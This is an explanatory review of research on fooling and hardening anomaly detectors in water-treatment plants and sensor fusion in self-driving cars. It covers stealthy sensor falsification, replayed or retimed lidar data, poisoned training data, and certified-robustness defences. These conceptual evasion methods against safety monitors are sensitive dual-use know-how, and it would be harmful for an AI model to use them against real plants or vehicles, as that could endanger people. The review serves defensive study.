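The SWaT dataset covers eleven days of operation, with attacks on the last four. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) count 36 attacks, some meant to overflow or drain tanks and others to burst pipes or stop filtration.

The SWaT recordings contain few coordinated attacks. *Security in Process* (2019) counts 36 attacks, of which only eight alter several points in the plant. *Intrusion Detection in Binary Process Data* (2020) counts 41 and reports that 18 of them had no observable influence on the process. A high detection rate on SWaT therefore mainly reflects how well a detector catches attackers who change one thing at a time.

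Even so, mined invariants miss many of these attacks. In a 2026 audit that Nijsse and colleagues cite, Geumhwan Cho found that such invariants flagged only 13 to 16 of the 36. Some of the missed attacks affected stages without meters, and others stayed within normal noise. Nijsse and colleagues count 35 attacks, and their five invariants detected 12. Relaxing the miner's settings produced nine invariants, which detected 20. The share of normal records that broke an invariant rose only from 0.21% to 0.36%.

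The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers relaxed the settings after seeing that the original ones had missed a ten-hour attack on the filtration stage. They also counted an attack as detected if more than 1% of its records broke an invariant. On WADI, a testbed for water distribution, the miner found no reliable mass balance because nobody meters consumers' water use, and its seven invariants detected three of 14 attacks.

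Different learned detectors miss different attacks. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks* (Kim, Yun and Kim, 2019) compares a new forecasting model with an earlier detector. Only the new model detected eight of the attacks, only the earlier detector caught another four, and both missed three. The scoring was generous because it counted any alert up to 15 minutes after an attack ended as a detection, and the shortest attack lasted two minutes.

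Ageing instruments also cause problems. Between the normal days and the attack days, SWaT's chemical sensors drifted by up to 18 standard deviations as reagents ran out and probes became dirty. Nijsse and colleagues left these sensors out of their detector because the drift would have overwhelmed the other signals. As a result, the detector can't detect an attack that shows up only in the chemistry.

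### Damage before the alarm

If an attacker knows the detector and always stays below its threshold, the detection rate is zero, however good the detector is. Urbina and colleagues therefore measured damage instead of detection rate, comparing the largest deviation an undetected attack can cause per unit of time with the average time between false alarms. Their motivating cases include the Stuxnet sabotage of centrifuges.

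One experiment used a room-sized water-treatment testbed with six stages. In one stage, the controller starts adding acid when the sensor reports a pH above 7.05 and stops when the reading falls below 6.95. Water with a pH below 5 would damage the filter membranes and pipes. A detector that combined a simple linear model with a stateful test caught every attack in the first round, including several random ones.

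In the second round, the attacker knew the model, the test and the threshold. Against a larger linear model, this attacker could push the pH below 5 in less than three minutes without an alarm. Against the best nonlinear model, the attack took more than five minutes. No model could prevent the attack indefinitely, but a slower attack gives operators more time to notice the problem in some other way.

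The stateful test helped more clearly when the attacker tried to overflow a tank. The controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so the attacker has to hide an error of 0.3 metres. Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes each. With a stateless test, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became frequent. CUSUM, the stateful test, prevented any spill at a setting that produced a false alarm every 170 minutes on average.

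They consider that false alarm rate tolerable, although it amounts to eight or nine a day from one tank. The estimate is also rough, because it comes from only eight hours of normal operation, with about three false alarms in that time.

False commands to pumps and valves were harder to hide than false readings, because the attacker can't predict exactly how the plant will respond. In the tank experiment, however, the attacker falsified the level but not the flows, which left a residual for CUSUM to accumulate.

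### Hiding from learned detectors

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) found in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* that replaying old readings to falsify many sensors at once works badly unless the attacker controls nearly all the readings, although researchers often assume it is a strong attack. When the attacker controlled less than 95% of the readings, replay increased the number of alarms because the old readings no longer matched the live ones. In a plant with 51 sensors and actuators, 95% means 49 of them.

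But other attacks need far fewer sensors. Erba and colleagues also concealed attacks from the detectors by changing subsets of the readings in ways that respected the relations between them. Their black-box attacks worked against three kinds of neural network, and they ran attacks in real time on an industrial testbed. Zizzo and colleagues tested a forecasting network trained on SWaT and hid the physical attacks from it by altering, on average, only 2.87 of the 12 sensors it monitored.

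The 95% figure therefore reflects a weakness of replay, not the number of sensors an attacker needs. Replay changes each reading without regard to how the detector will respond. An attacker who can choose the new values needs to change only enough readings to bring the total error below the threshold.

### The least evidence per unit of harm

Operators can't protect every sensor, so they need to know which groups of sensors would be most dangerous if an attacker controlled them. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues present a way to calculate this in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (October 2026). They consider a plant whose sensor readings go to both an anomaly detector and a second model that makes a decision, such as whether a cooler needs repair. The attacker controls a group M of sensors and wants to change the decision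 without triggering an alarm.

Their visibility margin is the least evidence that the attacker must show the detector per unit of harm to the decision:

Γ_M = min ‖J b‖ over all b with uᵀb = 1.

Here b lists the attacker's changes to the sensors in M. The vector u gives how strongly each change moves the decision in the harmful direction, so uᵀb = 1 fixes the harm at one unit. The matrix J gives how strongly each change moves the detector's residuals, and the bars denote the size of that movement relative to ordinary noise. A margin of zero means the group has a harmful blind direction. This extends the Hc condition for linear systems to trained models and to harm measured on a particular decision.

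In the tank with two instruments, we can express the inflow as the rise in level it should cause and take the noise in the mass balance to be 1 mm. The harm is the error in the reported change of level, also in millimetres. An attacker who controls only the level sensor has a margin of 1, because each millimetre of harm moves the residual by a millimetre. If the attacker also controls the inflow meter, the margin falls to zero, because they can falsify both readings consistently and leave the residual unchanged.

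Now add a second inflow meter that the attacker can't reach, with ten times as much noise. The margin rises to about 0.1. The attack is no longer perfectly invisible, but an error of 10 mm produces only about as much evidence as ordinary noise. (The figures are again invented.)

J and u are slopes measured at one operating point, so the margin is accurate for small changes. A pair with a margin of zero is blind "to first order", but a larger change may still trigger the alarm because the detector's response is nonlinear.

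### What the margin revealed

Chebolu and colleagues applied this to recordings from a laboratory hydraulic rig with 17 measurement channels. They summarised each channel by five statistics, such as its mean and maximum, which gave 85 features. Four decision models classified the condition of the cooler, a valve, the pump and the accumulator (a vessel that stores fluid under pressure). The detector used PCA to monitor the eight combinations of features that varied least in normal operation.

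This detector worked well by ordinary standards, raising false alarms on 3.18% of normal cycles and catching 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel. But when Chebolu and colleagues paired each decision with groups of one to four channels, it was blind, to first order, on 64.7% of the pairs.

The two percentages describe different attackers, so they are less directly comparable than they appear. The first comes from random changes to one channel, and the second from optimized changes to as many as four. The number of combinations the detector monitors also explains much of the blindness. The attacker can scale or shift each channel, so a group of three channels offers six adjustments. If the detector monitors only four combinations, some mixture of the six adjustments must leave all four unchanged, at least to first order. The detector was blind on at least 98.9% of the pairs when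 it monitored four or fewer combinations, and on none when it monitored all 85.

The danger also depends on the decision the readings are used for. With the same detector and the same two channels, a temperature sensor and a vibration sensor, the margin was about 450 times smaller for decisions about the accumulator than for decisions about the cooler. An operator who rates a detector without considering how the readings are used would miss this difference.

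A small margin doesn't prove that an attack will succeed, so Chebolu and colleagues tested actual changes against the complete detector. They looked for cases in which the decision model had been right, then reported a healthier condition than the true one, and no alarm sounded. They compared three strategies on groups of one or two channels, for which the detector had no exact blind direction:

- Changes that pursued harm alone triggered the alarm in at least 94.8% of cases.
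- Changes that pursued stealth alone triggered it in 36.5% of cases, but caused a falsely reassuring error in only 5.1% to 7.3%.
- Changes that took both into account triggered it in 49.2% of cases and caused such an error in 11.9% to 16.9%.

So even this detector caught about half of the attacks designed with the margin in mind. The 36.5% and 49.2% are medians over five ways of dividing the data. On four of the five, the third strategy also caused more harmful errors without raising an alarm than stealth alone did, mostly when the changes were small.

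GDN and TranAD had no exact blind direction in any of the 128 combinations of sensor group and decision tested, but their margins ranged from 0.0029 to 1,138 for GDN and from 0.010 to 3,112 for TranAD. On each division of the data, attacks guided by the margin exposed 24 to 34 vulnerable combinations for GDN and 24 to 39 for TranAD. A detector that responds at least slightly to every possible change can therefore still respond too weakly to some harmful ones.

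Keeping the detector secret would give limited protection. Attacks designed on substitute models caused median harm of 0.058 to 0.156, compared with 0.155 for attacks designed on the real models. Some of the substitutes were trained on only a tenth of the training data.

The margin worked well for deciding which sensors to check first, but no better than a simpler method. Of 680 test cases, 94 contained a real failure. Ten checks in order of the margin found a median of four failures, compared with none in random order. Ranking the cases by how strongly the sensors affected the decision, without using the detector, also found four. The margin has the advantage of showing which changes the detector is poor at detecting, and so where another check would help.

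The clearest example of such a check comes from farming. Chebolu and colleagues built a detector for crop data from five sources: rainfall, temperature, irrigated area, nitrogen fertiliser and acreage. Six of the 31 groups of sources had a harmful blind direction. Adding a direct check on fertiliser reduced that number to two, and adding another on acreage reduced it to zero. They also prove that an independent check can never lower the margin. For a learned detector, adding such a check is equivalent to protecting a flow meter.

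The tests cover one laboratory rig and one set of crop records. The attacker's false readings did not have to obey the rig's physics, so a separate physical check might have caught some of them. The margin also predicts damage poorly across operating conditions, and Chebolu and colleagues recommend it only for deciding what to test.

### Attacks in the training data

Developers can try to harden a detector by training it on generated attacks. In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) made 112,480 altered attack records, added them to SWaT's normal data and trained three classifiers on the combined data. They report 95% accuracy on real attacks.

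Accuracy is misleading here because 88% of the test records were normal. A random forest reached 88% accuracy by labelling every record normal, so it detected no attacks. The best classifier, which used gradient boosting, caught about 63% of the attack records without a false alarm. A single decision tree caught 46 of the 53,900 attack records in its worst run and 31,973 in its best.

The test was also easier than it sounds, because Mustafa and colleagues generated the altered records from the same attack data they used for testing. The classifiers had therefore trained on modified copies of the test attacks. The researchers did not design new attacks against the trained classifiers, so the experiment shows only that generated examples can help a classifier recognise known attacks.

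Attack records labelled as normal can also get into the training data, by accident or through tampering. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on eleven detectors trained on SWaT. They inserted attack records equal to between 1% and 10% of the normal ones, and in a separate test added noise to normal records. The table gives results for eight of the eleven. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

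| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1, clean training data | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstructs a sequence | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Density of nearby training records | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based | Angles to nearby training records | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstructs a single record | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbour | Distance to nearby training records | 0.848 | 0.648 |
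| One-class SVM | Boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Main combinations of readings | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate it | 0.733 | 0.000 |

Detectors that judge a reading by its neighbours lost the most performance when the training data contained attack records, because similar attacks then had a close neighbour there and looked normal. The LSTM autoencoder, the best detector on clean data, saw its score fall from 0.881 to 0.440 at only 1% contamination. PCA summarises the whole dataset, so a few bad records hardly change it. Noise in the normal records had little effect on any detector, though Ozbek and colleagues tested only one noise level.

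The losses may be exaggerated because Ozbek and colleagues drew the inserted records at random from the attack period. Some therefore came from the same attacks as the test records and could be only seconds apart from them. The isolation forest lost nothing, but its stability is of little use because it missed 42% of attack records even with clean training data.

Invariants can screen training data before a detector learns from it. Nijsse and colleagues rejected any batch in which more than 1% of the records broke one of their nine invariants. This stopped 57 of 60 batches that contained replayed attacks. When the attacker knew the invariants and corrected the data to fit them, 38 of the 60 got through.

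However, the corrections alone removed 55% of the damage that the false data did to the detector, and the screening brought the total to 78%. In one corrected batch, a flow meter read −62 cubic metres an hour, a strong backward flow that none of the nine invariants ruled out.

### Which detectors held

Some detectors still raise the alarm after an attacker starts to hide. In *PIA*, Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026) had a language model write the detector. The model received a description of a plant and tools for testing proposed relations on normal data, and submitted a list of physical residuals. The finished detector is a fixed set of about twenty equations and runs without the language model.

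Detectors written by Claude Opus 5.5 were tested on BATADAL, a simulated city water network with 43 signals. Most of the benchmark's attacks hide their effects by replaying or shifting readings. Claude's detectors averaged an F1 of 0.878 on the test attacks, compared with 0.504 for the best of six statistical and learned detectors. In the four test attacks that hid their effects by replaying or shifting readings, none of those six kept the alarm on for more than 36% of an attack, while the physical residuals kept it on for between 82% and 99%.

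Ruzbahani and colleagues' explanation is that learned detectors mostly capture the largest variations in the data, which in a water network come from daily demand and pump switching. If a tank's level swings by 2 metres a day while its relation to a nearby pressure gauge holds to within 2 cm, a false shift of 20 cm is small beside the daily swing but ten times the tolerance of the relation. Replayed pressures at a pumping station revealed one of the BATADAL attacks because they no longer agreed with live readings from the station next to it.

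A detector that checks tight relations between readings can still miss attacks if it checks too few of them. The PCA detector on the hydraulic rig also monitored the combinations that varied least, but it monitored only eight, and a group of sensors could often change together without disturbing any of them. The BATADAL detectors covered each component with several overlapping relations, some of which involved readings that the attacker had left alone. They gave less protection where that coverage ran out. For example, one attack altered a tank level only on its way to a controller, while the level reported to the operators stayed in its normal range, and the alarm was on for only 19% of the attack.

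The language model also had to test the relations on the plant's own data. Without the testing tools, it wrote sensible equations that were too loose, and F1 fell by 0.28. When it had the tools but was given only anonymous signal names, F1 was still 0.858. This makes it unlikely that the model had simply memorized the benchmark, which has been public since 2018.

None of these attacks was adaptive, because the benchmark's designers created them years before the detector existed. An attacker who knew the twenty equations would try to falsify every reading in each equation the attack violated. Ruzbahani and colleagues argue that this would mean falsifying readings well beyond the attacked component, but they did not measure how many.

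## Checking sensors against each other in vehicles

Ruzbahani and colleagues' water-network detectors worked because false readings in one place contradicted live readings elsewhere. A car can check for similar contradictions between a camera and a lidar that view the same scene.

Researchers who design attacks have mostly ignored cross-checking between sensors. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, only four had been tested against a system that combines sensors. The success rates of the other 55 are a poor guide to how well those attacks would work on a car that cross-checks its sensors.

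### Agreement between camera and lidar

A lidar detector outputs a box in three dimensions, while an ordinary camera detector outputs a flat rectangle in the image. To compare them, a program projects the lidar box onto the image and measures the overlap (IoU, for "intersection over union"):

IoU = (area that both boxes cover) / (area that at least one box covers).

The overlap score for a camera box and a lidar box is 1 if the boxes are identical and 0 if they don't touch. If the score exceeds a threshold, the program treats the two detections as one object. A phantom that exists only in the lidar data has no matching detection in the image, so the program can reject it.

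The overlap check largely misses changes in an object's distance along the line of sight. A lidar measures how far away each point is along a line that leaves the sensor at a known angle. If an attacker changes only these distances, an object appears to move towards the car or away from it but stays in almost the same place in the image. Hallyburton and four co-authors named this the frustum attack in 2022, because the space behind a rectangle in an image is a frustum, a pyramid with its top cut off. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) report in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* that an attacker can move an object by more than 40 metres while the overlap stays above 0.9.

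The lidar detector alone offers no protection when an attacker shifts the points that look like a car. It is designed to recognise a car at any position, so the shifted points still look like one.

Many fused systems also rely far more on lidar than on the camera. Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Would Trojans Do?*, tested EagerMOT, a program that tracks objects using detections from both sensors. Random errors of about 100 pixels in the camera detections barely affected it, but errors of about half a metre in the lidar detections seriously degraded its tracking. They also attacked Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator by falsifying the lidar data and leaving the camera data unaltered. A false object made the car brake hard, and old scans replayed in reverse order made it hit a stopped car.

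### A separate score for each sensor

Hallyburton and colleagues propose two defences. The first, a data-asymmetry monitor, changes how the tracking program decides whether an object is real. The program keeps a score for each candidate object,

L = log(P_T / P_F),

where P_T is the probability that the object is real and P_F the probability that it is a false alarm. A matching detection raises the score. A missing one changes it by log(1 − P_D), a negative number, where P_D is the probability that the sensor would detect a real object. Once the score passes a threshold, the program accepts the object.

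Suppose the camera should detect a real car in 90% of frames, and a phantom appears only in the lidar data. Each missing camera detection then lowers the score by 2.3. If the phantom moves so smoothly that each lidar match adds 3, the score still rises by 0.7 a frame. Starting from zero, it reaches 7 after ten frames, which corresponds to a 99.9% probability that the phantom is real. (The figures are invented.)

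The monitor also keeps a separate score for each sensor and rejects the object if the scores differ too much. In the example, the lidar score would be 30 and the camera score −23, so the gap would be easy to detect.

A frustum attack can still get past the monitor, because the camera keeps detecting something in the right part of the image and both scores rise. The second defence, track-level fusion, therefore also uses the camera image to estimate distance. The estimate is uncertain, but context in the image helps. The program tracks objects separately in the camera and lidar data and compares their 3D positions, so a car whose apparent position the attacker has shifted 20 metres along the line of sight no longer matches.

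Hallyburton and colleagues tested four designs on 36 scenes from KITTI and 135 from nuScenes, another public collection of driving data. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the attack increased the number of frames that looked dangerous, with KITTI first and nuScenes second.

| Attack on the lidar data | Lidar only | Ordinary fusion | Fusion with monitor | Track-level fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
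| False object | 97 / 100 | 56 / 36 | 25 / 22 | 3 / 2 |
| Old scans replayed forwards | 33 / 31 | 44 / 31 | 28 / 17 | 8 / 2 |
| Old scans replayed in reverse | 36 / 32 | 44 / 23 | 17 / 14 | 14 / 2 |
| Object moved along the line of sight | 65 / 67 | 60 / 57 | 35 / 41 | 0 / 1 |

Track-level fusion did best against every attack in the table. The paper's introduction claims less than 5% for all attacks, but the detailed results for replays on KITTI are 8% and 14%. It also claims the monitor keeps false-object attacks below 20%, but the detailed results are 25% and 22%.

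A more serious problem is that these percentages count only false danger, so they leave out attacks that make a dangerous scene look safe by hiding a real car. When the attack removed a car from the KITTI lidar data, ordinary fusion missed an extra 0.06 objects per frame on average, because the camera could still detect the car. The average was 0.42 with the monitor and 0.43 with track-level fusion. On nuScenes, it was 0.15 with ordinary fusion and 0.28 with either defence.

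Both defences made this attack more harmful because they treat any disagreement between sensors as a sign of a false object. When only the camera detects a real car, they discard the detection. Hallyburton and colleagues acknowledge that neither defence can distinguish an added object from a removed one. A third source, such as an independent radar, could help determine which sensor is right.

The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the monitor, but track-level fusion missed somewhat more real objects than the other designs even without an attack. The attacks followed fixed, non-adaptive plans that did not take the camera's distance estimates into account. An attacker who knew about track-level fusion could try shifting a car's reported position by less than the usual error in those estimates. Both defences assume that the attacker has compromised only one sensor. If the attacker can make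 the camera and lidar report the same false position, the scores and the tracks will agree, and there will be no mismatch for either defence to detect.

### Comparing descriptions of a scene

Hallyburton and Pajic propose defending against the frustum attack by comparing how objects are arranged in the camera and lidar data. A scene graph lists the objects in a scene and the relations between them, such as "the van is in front of the truck". For the camera, they use a model trained on images and text to produce the graph from a picture. For the lidar, they use fixed geometric rules to derive the relations from the detected boxes. In their proposed system, a program would first check each graph against common sense and physical knowledge, then compare the two graphs.

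They demonstrate the comparison on a simulated scene with a car, a van, a bicycle and a truck. The attack moved the van in the lidar data while keeping it in the same part of the image. The overlap check did not detect the change, but the positions of the van and the truck differed between the two graphs.

Hallyburton and Pajic present this as a feasibility study with worked cases from a simulator and from nuScenes, and give no detection or false-alarm rates for them. These rates matter because either graph can contain ordinary errors, and the program must distinguish mismatches caused by an attack from those caused by noise. The comparison may also miss smaller changes in position. If a van 20 metres away appears at 30 metres, and the truck is at 60, the van is still in front of the truck.

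Hallyburton and Pajic describe their method as the first single-vehicle method shown to detect frustum attacks. Track-level fusion had already kept most of the resulting false objects out of the car's picture of the road, but without identifying them as attacks. Scene graphs could also show which relation is wrong, and perhaps what the attacker changed. But Hallyburton and Pajic assume that attackers cannot consistently compromise all the sensors at once. If both sensors place a van in the same false position, their graphs will match.

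### True data from the wrong moment

Cross-checks compare what two sensors recorded at the same time, so the car has to know when each reading was taken. Cameras typically take 30 to 60 pictures a second and lidars make 10 to 20 scans, so a program pairs them using their timestamps. In Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, the rule accepts a camera image and a lidar scan as a pair if

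|t_C − t_L| ≤ τ,

where t_C and t_L are the reported times and τ is the tolerance. The true times, u_C and u_L, play no part in this test. If an attacker gives an old scan a new timestamp, |t_C − t_L| stays small while |u_C − u_L| grows. Both the image and the scan are genuine, but they show different moments.

A small delay in one sensor's data can sharply reduce a detector's accuracy. Shahriar and colleagues delayed the lidar data in KITTI by one frame, about a tenth of a second, and the average precision of MVXNet, a camera-lidar detector, fell from 84.1 to 9.7 for cars. When they delayed the camera data by five frames, the average precision was still 84.0, so the detector must locate cars almost entirely from the lidar.

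The fall to 9.7 reflects misplaced boxes as well as missed cars, because the delay shifted boxes towards where the cars had been, and a box too far from the right place counts as an error. On nuScenes, delaying the lidar reduced BEVFusion's precision for cars from 88.8 to 30.5, and delaying both sensors reduced it to 9.6. The results were the same for delays of one to five frames, which is surprising because a longer delay should usually leave moving cars further from their boxes.

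A program that tracks cars in the KITTI dataset depended more on the camera. Its tracking accuracy fell from 82.1 to 22.1 when the camera was three frames late, but only to 80.9 when both sensors were five frames late. The smaller drop is less reassuring than it looks because the two streams agreed but, at ten frames a second, both were half a second old. A car travelling at 25 metres a second covers 12.5 metres in that time.

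Shahriar and colleagues also ran their attack against the Autoware driving software in simulation, where it caused collisions and needless braking.

Existing checks may overlook such delays. PhyScout looks for conflicts between sensors across space and time, but Shahriar and colleagues argue that timestamp changes within the tolerance τ create no obvious conflict. They base this on PhyScout's design and don't report testing it against the attack.

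To monitor time alignment, a program would have to estimate the true gap |u_C − u_L| from the contents of the data. When a car starts to turn, for instance, the camera and lidar views should rotate at the same moment. If the lidar view rotates a tenth of a second later, the lidar data are probably old.

This comparison assumes that at least one stream is current. If an attacker delays both streams by the same amount, they still match, and the monitor needs a third reference. A gyroscope could provide one because it measures the turn directly, but its data would have to reach the monitor by a route the attacker doesn't control. Authenticated timestamps would stop an outsider from relabelling old scans, but not an attacker who has taken over the sensor's computer.

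### Movement and lidar shadows

Real objects rarely appear from nowhere or jump sideways, so ADoPT checks whether lidar points are consistent across successive scans. PhyScout combines checks over time with comparisons between sensors. According to Zhang and colleagues, such checks work because many attackers can't control an error precisely or sustain it from frame to frame. If an attack has an 80% chance of working in each frame, independently of the others, it has a 26% chance of working in six frames in a row. Zhang and colleagues expect consistency checks to work best outdoors, where a scene contains many features to compare.

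Replayed data are harder to catch because the objects in them moved naturally when they were recorded. PercepGuard, for example, checks whether an object's movement suits its label, so a "pedestrian" moving like a car would raise suspicion. Shahriar and colleagues point out that a replayed lidar scan can pass this test because it has both a plausible path and the right label. Checks on movement assume that the attacker can't supply a believable history of movement, but a recording of real traffic provides one.

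Lidar shadows provide evidence within a single scan, and Shadow-Catcher checks for them. A solid object blocks the laser beams, so the lidar should record no ground for some distance behind it. On flat ground, if the lidar is at height H and an object of height h stands at distance d, similar triangles give a shadow of length

s = dh / (H − h),

provided that the object is lower than the lidar. With the lidar at 2 metres, a box 1 metre high and 10 metres away should cast a 10-metre shadow. If the scan contains points from the ground just behind the box, the box probably isn't solid.

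This check works only if the attacker leaves some beams alone. If the attacker sends false signals for only a few beams, the others still record the road behind the phantom. But an attacker who controls the lidar's data could change the distance reported for every beam that would have hit a real box in the same place. If the lidar reports one distance per beam, this would also remove the ground points behind the phantom, leaving a shadow of the right shape.

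Like other physical checks, shadow checks can't detect most attacks that use real objects. They are also little help in detecting a car that has vanished from the data, unless the attacker has left the car's shadow behind.

### A phantom on both sensors

*Cross-Modal Phantom* (April 2026) examines attacks that falsify both camera and lidar data. Its experiments inserted a phantom car into 200 KITTI scenes and a phantom pedestrian into another 200, each 20 to 40 metres away. An attack counted as successful if the detector reported the right kind of object in the right place with a confidence above 0.5. The attack succeeded for 176 cars and 166 pedestrians, or 85.5% of the phantoms.

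It isn't clear that the camera contributed to this result. *Cross-Modal Phantom* describes an early-fusion system that attaches image features to lidar points before passing them to a detector, PointPillars. But PointPillars as first published takes only lidar data as input, and Hallyburton and colleagues use it that way. The paper reports results from a "pre-trained PointPillars model" and includes no comparison in which only the lidar data were false. If that model used only lidar data, the false image had no effect on the 85.5% result.

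Other evidence suggests that false lidar data could be enough. When Hallyburton and colleagues inserted false objects into KITTI lidar data, PointPillars detected an average of 0.87 extra false objects per frame. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the attacks and scoring rules differ.

The phantoms in the April study were also copies of real cars and pedestrians from other KITTI scenes. A good detector should recognise points that a real car produced, so a high attack success rate may partly reflect how well the detector recognises real objects. The researchers could have measured this by testing how often the detector found real cars and pedestrians at the same distances.

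No consistency check was running either. The paper describes the false scan as all the real points plus the phantom's points, so the scan would still include ground behind the phantom that a real object would have hidden. The camera and lidar data were therefore coordinated but not fully physically consistent, and Shadow-Catcher or a similar check might have detected the inconsistency.

The study supports only the conclusion that a standard detector with no added checks often accepts a realistic copy of an object. Because the experiment used altered recordings, it doesn't show that anyone could produce such a phantom on a road. It doesn't measure how a defended system would respond, or test a phantom that also cast the right shadow and moved naturally.

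### Several models reading one camera

Lidar can't check some of what the camera reports, such as the wording of a road sign. In those cases, a developer can give the same image to two models that perform different tasks and compare their answers.

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, pair an object detector, which draws boxes, with a segmentation model, which traces the outline of each object. Two detections match if they overlap enough and have the same label. If the detector finds N_det objects, the segmentation model finds N_seg and M of them match, the paper's consistency score is equivalent to

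C = 2M / (N_det + N_seg).

If one model finds ten objects, the other finds eight, and six match, C is 12/18, or about 0.67. The program raises an alarm when C falls below a threshold.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 driving images from the BDD100K dataset, with attacks that could alter each pixel by up to 16 of its 255 brightness levels. The probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scored lower than a randomly chosen clean one was above 85% for every pair of models and 99.9% for the best pair.

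The best pairs of models had similar designs. An attack on one model often fools a similar one, and this happened in these tests, but the two models reported different false objects. When the models had less in common, the second often kept working normally, so their outputs differed less.

An attacker who knows about the check can try to make the models' false answers agree. Chen and colleagues tested such an adaptive attack on one pair of models. The attack cut the detector's average precision from 29.8 to 1.2 and the segmentation model's from 19.8 to 2.7. The average consistency score was 0.91 on clean images, about 0.1 or less when an attack targeted only one model, and 0.52 under the adaptive attack. The check still separated attacked images from clean ones with a probability of 0.95.

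A better version of this attack might bring the scores closer to normal. Consistency rose as the attack put more weight on agreement, and Chen and colleagues think the way it measures agreement could be improved.

A developer also can't tell from the 0.95 how many attacks the check would catch at an acceptable false-alarm rate. The paper reports a 99.9% detection rate for its best pair under an ordinary attack, but no false-alarm rate at the same threshold. The system processes 20 images a second, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean one false alarm every five seconds on average.

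Unlike the checks between sensors, this check doesn't need a second, uncompromised source. It assumes that an attack will make the two models fail in different ways. If the camera data contain a complete and convincing phantom, both models should detect it and the score will stay high.

Chen and colleagues also tried the check on a moving vehicle, using a printed stop sign designed to fool the object detector. The detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still found it, and the system logged an alarm without changing how the vehicle drove. The road test was easier than the adaptive test on recorded images because Chen and colleagues did not design the sign to fool the segmentation model too.

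## Certificates for a single prediction

Chen and colleagues' two-model check still worked against an attack designed to beat it, but someone may design a better one. A certificate removes that doubt by proving that no change within a stated set can alter the model's answer.

Developers can't get such a proof by trying every possible change. Brau and colleagues explain that exact verification is NP-complete for a common type of neural network, which makes it too slow for large models. Faster methods calculate a distance within which the answer is guaranteed not to change, although the true safe distance may be much larger.

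### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, because it needs only the classifier's answers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard version in 2019. Given an input x and a trained model f, a program does the following:

1. It makes many copies of x and adds random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
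2. It runs f on every copy.
3. It gives the most common answer.

Let pA be the probability that f gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed answer can't change under any alteration shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input numbers. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28.

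If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The formula works because a small alteration barely changes which noisy copies the model is likely to receive. An alteration of length r can lower Φ⁻¹(pA) and raise Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most r/σ each. In the example, the two values start 2.56 apart and approach each other by at most 4 per unit of length, so they can't meet until the alteration's length reaches at least 0.64.

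A radius of 0.64 is small for an image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and changing each of them by less than half a brightness level out of 255 is enough to reach the radius. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three numbers by 1 each, a distance of 1.73, which is outside the radius.

Adding more noise can enlarge the radius, but the model then has to recognise noisier copies and makes more mistakes. *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026) describes this trade-off for a learned gas sensor.

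The number of copies also limits the radius. The program cannot compute pA exactly, so it uses a cautious lower bound estimated from the votes. If it runs 10,000 copies and requires 99% confidence, even a unanimous vote shows only that pA is at least 0.9995, which limits R to about 1.66 when σ is 0.5. Doubling that limit without adding noise would take more than 200 billion copies. The guarantee is also only probable, because for any given input there is up to a 1% chance that the lower bound on pA is too high and the radius too large.

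### Networks with a known limit on change

A Lipschitz-bounded network gives a certificate without any voting. A function F has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input:

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖.

A classifier computes a score for each possible answer and chooses the highest. If F_A is the highest score and F_B the second highest, the answer can't change within a distance of

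(F_A − F_B) / (√2 L).

The √2 appears because the attacker's most efficient strategy is to lower the winning score and raise the runner-up by the same amount. With scores of 3.0 and 1.6 and L = 1, the certified radius is 1.4/1.41, or about 0.99. The network already computes these scores, so the certificate takes one run of the model, and the guarantee doesn't depend on random sampling.

It is hard to find a small enough L. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid bound, but it is often too large to be useful. If each of 32 layers can at most double a change, the product is about four billion. Designers therefore build each layer so that it can't enlarge a change, for example with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without altering its length. They also train the network to keep the top two scores far apart.

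Brau and colleagues use one small photograph to show why the constant matters. An ordinary network scored the right answer 10.2 above the runner-up, but an alteration of length 0.07 was enough to remove that lead. A Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of 0.24 for the same photograph.

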